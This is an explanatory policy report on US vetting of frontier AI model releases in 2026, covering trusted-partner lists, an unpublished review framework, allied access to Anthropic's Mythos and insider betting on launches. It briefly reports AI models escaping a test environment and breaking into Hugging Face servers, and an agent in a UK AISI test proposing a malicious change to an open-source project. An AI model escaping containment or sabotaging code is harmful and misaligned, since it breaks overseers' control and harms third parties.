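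The critics' claim is harder to judge in OpenAI's case. No official is known to have cited a law that required OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so in legal terms the White House was right that the company didn't need permission. But the government had just shut off Anthropic's best models with 90 minutes' notice, and the Center for American Progress thinks this frightened OpenAI into agreeing. That is plausible, but fear can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

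The critics' best evidence is the Politico report, which suggests that Amodei turned down requests to withdraw Fable 5 before 12 June. If he did, the government's order followed a developer's refusal. One case doesn't prove that every refusal would lead to an order, and officials could cite a specific jailbreak, but any developer that gets a similar request now has to consider the possibility. If a developer declined a request and launched on schedule without penalty, that would be good evidence that the process is voluntary.

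Some critics of the June restrictions want the government to have a formal power to stop a release. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and set out in law. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials had 60 days from 2 June to design their own framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it.

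A proper licensing law could give companies more protection than OpenAI's customers had in June. A company denied a licence can usually find out what the requirements were and challenge the decision. A customer that officials removed from OpenAI's list would have had no formal decision to challenge, and might never have known it was on the list.

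## The US trusted partner programme and its unpublished rules

By mid-July anyone could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but officials kept vetting the companies that would get the next models early. This vetting has become a standing programme, and the government calls its members trusted partners. The government has written rules for reviewing models before release but has shown them only to some AI companies.

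### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the 2 June order had called for. It collects reports of flaws from many industries and sets priorities for dealing with them. The White House did not disclose the companies taking part, their terms or the programme's legal basis, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI records. Gold Eagle appears to rely on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. The law was due to lapse on 30 September, and an official said at the launch that without its renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

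Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government would have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and apparently on only one for the part about Gold Eagle.

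Quartz reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves AI releases. The White House had issued a similar denial over GPT-5.6 about a week earlier. The official did not directly address who approves the firms that get a model before release.

Better evidence came on 30 October, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, answered Protect Democracy's request for records. It withheld all of them but had to list them. The list includes 28 messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says the list describes these messages as emails and one Commerce Department letter that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The office said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists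 submitted to it.

It seems that developers send officials lists of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. This fits what Sam Altman told his staff, that the government was "approving access customer by customer", much better than it fits the White House's denials. The messages are secret, though, so this doesn't prove that officials ever rejected anyone.

CNBC's sources were probably right that the government controlled the lists, but they may have named the wrong programme. The messages began 19 days before the White House announced Gold Eagle. The customer lists also went to the National Cyber Director's office, whereas the June order made the Treasury responsible for the clearinghouse.

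### What the August framework reportedly contains

The June order gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Their seven-page document is dated 31 July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August the White House went through the framework with these three companies, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework. The administration says it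 is talking to "many more" companies than the three that saw the draft.

The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. The order had based coverage on measured hacking ability. Officials have much more discretion if they must also decide what counts as a national security risk.

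A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before release, and officials reportedly want a version as close to launch-ready as possible. Reviewing a near-final version should avoid a problem with the testing of GPT-4, where many of the experts examined a version that the public never received. But the review may then start too late to prevent an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

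During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a developer would have to restrict its own use of its best model for up to a month. That would narrow the gap in access between insiders and outsiders, but it would be surprising for a company to agree to this voluntarily. Alternatively, the rule may only limit who can reach the copy under review.

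### The exemption for open models

Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). A practical reason to treat these models differently is that nobody can withdraw them after release, whereas a developer can limit a closed model to partners, widen access in stages and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But this makes a review before release more useful for open models, since it is the last chance to stop a dangerous one.

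A stronger argument for the exemption is that a rule covering open models would mostly slow down American ones. Many leading open models come from Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to send unreleased models to Washington. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks called its performance "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark is weak evidence of hacking ability, and Dahlkamp and colleagues write that open models did not yet match the best American models. If they catch up, trusted partners will lose their head start when a comparable open model is released, however long the government holds back the American models.

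American developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open models also told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit one voluntarily. They have had few chances to ask. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

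### What the government has refused to publish

The government had published none of the framework by early November. According to Protect Democracy, an official told reporters in August that the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified. The group asked for the records four days later and sued on 1 September. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

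The government's reply on 30 October covered 30 records totalling 60 pages, all of which it withheld. The records were the framework, 28 messages about partners, and a draft executive order dated 24 May with discussion of legal authority. The government cited this draft as its record of the legal basis for both the framework and Gold Eagle. President Trump signed the final order nine days after the draft's date, so the only legal analysis officials identified predates the programme it is supposed to support.

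One ground for withholding the framework is the national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. It applies only to properly classified information, but the official in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or it may include some classified passages. Another exemption protects presidential communications, legal advice and discussion before a decision. It fits the draft order better than a finished framework that companies have agreed to follow. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the grounds for withholding.

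On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included conservative and libertarian groups, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories accept that officials may have good reason to withhold some parts, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They worry that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress is trying to write AI law without seeing the rules already in use.

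### How a company becomes a trusted partner

Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but companies didn't know how to get it. A security firm couldn't tell whether to apply to OpenAI, the National Cyber Director or some other agency, or whether officials cared about how many hospitals it protected, how well it guarded its own computers, or something else.

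The withheld messages suggest that officials may pick partners from developers' customer lists. If so, a firm probably has to be a customer already or persuade a developer to nominate it. This would be much easier for a large company that spends millions of dollars a year on AI than for a small one that maintains software for water plants. It would be a strange way to choose defenders, although developers may add other organisations to their lists.

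Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, explain why membership matters commercially. A government review that delays a model generally delays it for every business, so the delay alone gives none of them an advantage. A business falls behind when it can't get the model but a competitor can, as a trusted partner. Hayes and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies to seek early-access relationships with developers and to build products that can switch to another model. The advice is sensible, but if enough firms follow it, developers will have even more influence over who is on the lists.

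### The case for secrecy

TechRadar reports that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information. It has said little else in public, but there is a good argument for hiding the threshold. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes 30 of 50 simulated attacks. A developer that knew this could train its model to complete 29, avoid the review, and restore the missing skill in an update after launch. A foreign intelligence service could use the same tests as a target for its own models, and would learn which kinds of attack the US wasn't testing for.

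There is also a case for keeping the partners' names secret. A published list could help a thief steal an unreleased model through a partner with weaker security than the developer. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview apparently got in through a contractor. A developer may also want to keep its customer list from competitors, and might tell officials less if it expected them to publish what it told them.

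None of this justifies hiding the rules for choosing partners. A foreign spy would gain very little from learning that a partner must, say, run a power grid or maintain widely used software. Published rules might help an impostor write a convincing application, but officials should check applicants' claims anyway.

### The case for publication

Secret criteria favour companies already in contact with officials, because they can ask what the rules mean and prepare for them. A rejected firm doesn't know what to improve and may not know that anyone considered it. Protect Democracy points out that a partner's competitors also can't tell what it has learned, and a software supplier's clients can't tell whether the supplier has early access.

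Publication would also make favouritism easier to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but outsiders currently have no way to find out. The administration also has a conflict of interest, because it reviews Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court over the "supply chain risk" label. On 3 September, the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos.

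Other researchers could also help find gaps in the framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports within about six weeks. Protect Democracy notes that people working on the problem those reports describe can't know whether the government's review tests for it. Officials could tell them without publishing the tests.

The government may have no written criteria for partners, and officials may simply judge each name on a developer's list. If so, publishing the framework would not help excluded companies much until the government wrote some rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST write them, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, which should give a small water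 company a better chance than a rule based on size or spending.

The same proposal includes a way to check the secret threshold without revealing it. The director of the NSA currently both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside government can catch a mistake. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the benchmark. They already have secure facilities and don't need money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could more easily resist pressure from OpenAI than from the government.

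### What could be published safely

Most of the disagreement is over parts of the programme that would be of little use to an attacker:

| Part of the programme | Main risk of publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests and the exact threshold | Developers or adversaries could train models to suit them | Keep secret, with a cleared outside assessor |
| General definition of a covered model | Very small; much of it has leaked | Publish |
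| Timetable, and which agencies take part | Very small | Publish |
| Security measures during a review | Some details could help a thief | Publish the duties, withhold the technical details |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Impostors could tailor their applications | Publish |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves could target them; developers' customers become known | Publish numbers and sectors at once, most names after general release |
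| Legal authority | Very small | Publish a summary |

Developers have already published some of this information. Anthropic named eleven Glasswing partners on the day it announced the project, and in October it published requirements for each level of its security programme. Neither step is known to have caused a theft. Naming partners after a model's public release would also remove much of the security risk, because there is less reason to steal a model from a partner once anyone can buy it. This doesn't apply to partners that keep a version with fewer safeguards, but officials could withhold their names for longer.

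A published summary of the criteria would let a rejected company argue that it met them, which it currently can't do. But a summary would not satisfy everyone. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on oversight of frontier AI, told Fortune that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited group of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The partners' head start was therefore very short, perhaps a single day over some users. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human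 guidance.

OpenAI most likely proposed the organisations for Daybreak, its own programme, and government officials cleared at least some of them. The launch reports don't mention officials choosing members, but CNBC had reported in July that the list would need government approval, and the government's messages about cleared partners continued until two weeks after Astra's launch. Outsiders can't confirm this arrangement because the government has not disclosed which models the messages concern or whether Astra was officially a covered model.

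The limited start was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A few days is enough for a company to scan important code and fix an urgent flaw in a service it runs itself, but far too short for most other repairs. Suppose attackers with the model would find 100 serious flaws in the partners' software. If the partners find 80 of them first but can fix only one in twenty of those before the wider release, attackers would still have 96 to use. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, after a much longer head start.

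A few days of early access can be more useful for catching problems with the model itself. Partners might notice that it deletes files or that a safeguard blocks ordinary security work, much as Cognition found faults in Claude Sonnet 4.5 within days. The lead was only a small commercial advantage. Astra came out 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, so a three-day lead would be about 5 per cent of that interval.

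Defenders got a more lasting advantage from a different restriction. OpenAI said it would limit Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers even after the wider release. Their advantage lasts as long as OpenAI maintains the restriction and attackers have nothing as good. For a security company, joining this group probably matters much more than getting the ordinary version of Astra a few days early.

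OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it realised how capable the model might be. That delay may have protected the public more than the partners' early access did, since it gave OpenAI time to improve the safeguards everyone would rely on. It isn't known how much of that time the government spent with the model, or whether officials asked for any changes.

Government vetting can also continue after a launch, as it does for Anthropic's least restricted level of security access. Applicants for that level can at least read Anthropic's requirements before they apply.

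## Governments and banks outside the United States

Governments outside the United States have no say in who becomes a trusted partner, although they are responsible for banks and power grids that the same models could be used to attack. In 2026 they had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview and its successors, and from June they had to negotiate with the US government too.

### Who could use the models

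| Body | Known access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 by August; not Mythos 5.1 before its launch |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offered Mythos in late May, testing Mythos 5 by 10 September; not Mythos 5.1 |
| European Central Bank | No Mythos model as of early May |
| Euro zone banks | No Mythos model as of 7 July |
| Japan's three largest banks | Expected to get Mythos Preview in May |

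UK AISI was the only government body outside the US that received Mythos Preview for safety testing in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts.

On 1 September, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this had never happened with a major model and that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic didn't explain the decision. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so there was probably no general ban on British testing yet.

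Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico story summarised in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows developers to share their models with Britain but doesn't require them to.

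EU institutions waited much longer. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting in the spring with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By then, finance ministers and the European Central Bank were demanding access. The Next Web reported that they had learned Mythos Preview had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

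Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency didn't have it yet (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The Commission confirmed 104 days later that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to months of argument over the nature and scope of access and to the US restrictions in June. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. According to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, OpenAI was quicker to share its models with the EU, and by September ENISA also had GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

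Banks in the euro zone had less success in gaining access than the agencies. In April, sources told Reuters that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon. The Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European governments to make an official request to the company "or rather the United States", according to StratNews Global. He had apparently realised, two months before the export restrictions, that the decision might not be Anthropic's. The banks were still excluded in July. Japanese banks seem to have had more success, since Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* says that Japan gained access while Europe did not.

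### How the European Central Bank supervised a risk it could not test

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro zone's largest banks, so it had to judge whether they could withstand an attacker with a model like Mythos. In mid-April its supervisors were gathering information about the model and preparing to question the banks about it, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Neither the ECB nor the banks had used Mythos. In early May, ECB president Christine Lagarde said the lack of access put the ECB at a disadvantage (Insurance Journal, 2026).

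On 7 July the ECB gave banks until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks. Claudia Buch, the ECB's chief supervisor, told them to protect internet-connected systems first, fix flaws faster, improve monitoring and replace ageing technology, Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. The ECB postponed a separate survey of banks' technology to free up resources for this.

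This is good advice whatever Mythos can do, but it is hard to judge the resulting plans without the model. If a bank promises to fix any serious flaw within ten days, that is fast enough if an attacker using Mythos would need a month to turn the flaw into a working attack, but an attacker who needs only two days would leave the bank exposed for eight days each time. A supervisor with the model could measure how long an attack takes on a copy of the bank's systems, whereas the ECB had to rely on information from others.

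None of the available sources could show how vulnerable a particular bank's systems were to the model. Anthropic had described flaws in browsers and operating systems, but not in any bank's payment software, and it had a commercial interest in how people saw the model. UK AISI was more independent, but it had tested the model on a simulated network. The banks knew their own systems best, but they couldn't run the model themselves and had a reason to sound well prepared.

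EU law didn't help much. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology risks in finance, provides for simulated attacks on banks but doesn't guarantee anyone the tools to carry them out. A bank could therefore withstand a simulated attack that used an older model and still be vulnerable to one that used Mythos.

The ECB could get some information indirectly. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries, through its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026)). Such a briefing can alert supervisors to a kind of attack they hadn't considered, but they can't use it to check a particular bank. From July, banks could scan their code with Fable 5, although its safeguards blocked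 some security work.

The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve took a gentler approach than the ECB. "It's not about issuing edicts," Bailey said on the day of the ECB's letter. The British and American authorities may have been calmer because they knew more about Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had tested and JPMorgan Chase was using. But the Bank of England does not usually set public deadlines for cyber defences, so its tone may have had little to do with Mythos.

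### What the June restrictions meant for allies

The directive of 12 June applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that the most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", and the prime minister's office lobbied for an exemption. One source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The article also reports that officials had meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether and weren't aiming at Britain or Europe.

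ENISA lost its expected access before it had started using the model. Some organisations kept the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them.

At the G7 summit in France that month, representatives of several countries discussed a way round the restrictions with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The plan would give advanced American models to selected "trusted partners", which one diplomat said could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). The summit ended without an agreement, and only American organisations got Mythos 5 back later that month.

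Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes makes the US less safe too. In a shared emergency, such as a financial crash caused by AI, governments would need common evidence and some practice working together. This point seems strong because banks in different countries use the same suppliers and owe one another money, so a successful attack on a European bank could quickly affect an American one. Chatham House also argues that restricting a model just before release does not slow development.

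*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, focuses more on how allies will react. The restrictions showed allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, so RUSI expects more of them to build their own models or use open ones, many of which are Chinese. Its examples include a planned British "fully sovereign frontier AI model" backed by BAE Systems and other companies, and a European Commission package to support home-grown technology. Both were announced around the time of the restrictions, but planning must have begun earlier, so they are better evidence of an existing worry than of a reaction to the directive.

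Some Americans had a similar concern. President Trump had set up a programme in 2025 to sell American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, his former adviser, said the abrupt restrictions showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. The White House replied that it was trying to "balance" innovation and national security. One lobbyist told Axios that the episode might be a one-off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*), but Washington made its request about British testers less than three months after the restrictions ended.

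### Why Washington wants to go first

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration said in June that it feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse the models. This is a reason to require strict security from allies, but a British laboratory isn't necessarily easier to break into than the American organisations that kept or regained access.

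In September the White House had a different reason for wanting to review new models before British testers saw them. It wanted to secure US systems first. This is the head-start argument for Project Glasswing applied to a country. It could justify a delay of a few weeks, but only if the US uses the time to secure its systems. Even a short delay can harm testing. If a US review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model as soon as it ends, British testers get the model on the same day as the public, too late to influence its safeguards.

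*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunt explanation: "Because they're American companies". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on the UK AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

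Testing can also cause harm. During a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The institute says it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and its review covered 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials could cite this incident as a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that American testing is safer, because OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July.

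The US loses testing capacity by excluding UK AISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, a model that only CAISI has tested may reach American customers with faults that UK AISI would have caught.

### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission has a legal route to these models that the other foreign governments in this section lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

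Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. It may request source code and access through the model's ordinary programming interface or other technical means. Each request must include reasons and a deadline. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

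RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the US order of 2 June. But the US government can see a model before anyone else does, whereas the AI Act mostly applies once a developer has placed a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there commercially, whether free or paid. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model is in development months before it has a clear right to test it.

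In the spring a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the new powers would secure access to Mythos "if needed". He was probably right about Mythos 5. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has been on sale in Europe, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the model wasn't on the EU market. Mythos Preview is a harder case because it never went on general sale. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying one European company might be enough, but a developer that supplied only American companies could argue that the Act didn't apply.

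Article 92 also allows the Commission to evaluate a model, but it wouldn't give ENISA one to use for defence or banks one to search their own code, as they wanted. If the US government banned foreign access again, Anthropic would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. The Commission could respond by restricting the model in the EU, but this would limit European customers' access because of an American decision.

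ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration", and there's no sign that the Commission made a formal demand, though the possibility of one may have helped the negotiations.

### Agreements, shared results and home-grown models

A voluntary testing agreement can work very quickly, as UK AISI showed in April. Developers also benefit, because the institute has found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards that the companies then fixed. But either the developer or the White House can stop the testing. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Britain could require tests before a model goes on sale there, but a developer might then release it in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all.

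Sharing results is easier for Washington to accept because the model stays where it is, and one laboratory's findings can inform every government. However, governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or classified American assessments, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. The ECB also couldn't use general results to judge whether a particular bank's plan would work, though it could use a scan of that bank's own code. Extending Anthropic's scan service for business customers to supervised banks would solve much of the ECB's problem, but the banks would still have to trust Anthropic with their code or find a secure place to run the scan.

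Domestic models would remove the dependence on Washington, but a supervisor couldn't use one that is well behind Mythos to learn what Mythos would find. Open models are a quicker alternative. Andrew Strait of UK AISI said in June that they might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). On that estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early September and early November, around the time the ECB's banks had to submit their plans. Supervisors could use it to test the risk, but they would have no head start because attackers could download it the same day.

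Of these, a supervisor would probably find scan results for its own banks most useful in the short term, with an institute like UK AISI checking the developer's general claims. The Commission and ENISA are working on a European plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform should remove one cause of ENISA's long wait, the need to design secure arrangements from scratch for each model, but it won't help if Washington or the developer refuses to supply a model.

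## Trading on advance knowledge of models

People with advance knowledge of a model can bet on its release. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made a combined total of over $13,000, The Information reported.

### What the December bets show

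A Polymarket share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. At 20 cents a share, a winning bettor needs to stake $3,250 to make a $13,000 profit. At 91 cents, the same profit takes a stake of more than $130,000. Knowledge of a release date is therefore worth most while other traders still think that date is unlikely.

Aigazine's *Markets Watch for GPT-5.2 Garlic Launch* reported that traders put the chance of a release on 11 December at about 91 per cent before the launch, and that some Cursor users already had the model. By then, anyone who followed the rumours could have made the winning bet.

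Polymarket's records show what each account bet and won, but not who owned it. The Information's article raised the possibility that the owners worked at the technology companies. Outside testers could also have been the source of any advance knowledge. Business customers preparing launch-day announcements and reviewers under embargo usually need to know the launch date. Other testers know less. For example, OpenAI gave Nathan Labenz early access to GPT-4 without a launch date.早 access to a model was also not enough to win a bet. Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by December 9* gives the terms of a similar market, which did not count a closed beta or private access as a release.

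That market alone had 1,184 traders, so a few people would probably have done well by luck. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* doubted that anyone close to OpenAI would risk their position for a few thousand dollars. The doubt is reasonable for the four accounts, but at least one OpenAI employee did take such a risk.

### Firings and prosecutions

In February 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so it is unclear whether the trades were related to GPT-5.2.

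WIRED also published an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. That looks suspicious, but it would be better evidence if Unusual Whales had said how many new accounts bet on the wrong outcome in the same hours.

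The US authorities have pursued larger sums. On 27 May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he used Google's internal information to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's list of the year's most-searched people, not on an AI model. TechSpot's *Google engineer charged after allegedly using confidential data* reports Google's statement that he found the information with a tool open to all its employees. Developers that let their whole staff use an unreleased model have a similar problem, because thousands of people may know enough to place a bet.

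A case from September is closer to the position of an outside tester. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova (2026), *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Auditors, like external evaluators, see confidential information about companies that don't employ them. Polymarket had also referred dozens of its own users to the Justice Department by late August (Tupikova (2026), *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

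### How an unreleased model moves share prices

Much more money is at stake in the stock market. Cybersecurity shares were sensitive to Anthropic's products before Claude Mythos Preview was publicly known. After Anthropic announced on 20 February 2026 a tool for finding flaws in code, CrowdStrike's shares fell nearly 17 per cent in their worst four-day stretch since 2022, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026).

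News of Mythos leaked in late March. Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details* reports that share price falls by mid-session on 27 March ranged from 5.4 per cent for CrowdStrike to 8.3 per cent for Tenable, which sells software for finding security flaws. In April, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its launch partners, and both stocks rose.

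| Event in 2026 | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code-scanning tool, 20 to 24 February | down nearly 17% | down 8.6% |
| Mythos leak, by 15:15 GMT on 27 March | down 5.4% | down 5.5% |
| Both named as Mythos partners, April | up 6.2% | up nearly 5% |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, also fell by about 1 per cent on the day after the leak, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*. A market-wide fall of that size would explain only a small part of the security firms' losses. The April figures are less reliable. They come from Smalera (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos Just Broke Cybersecurity's Business Model*, an article on a site that sells shares in private companies. It doesn't compare the two gains with the rest of the market that day, so part of the rise may have had nothing to do with Mythos.

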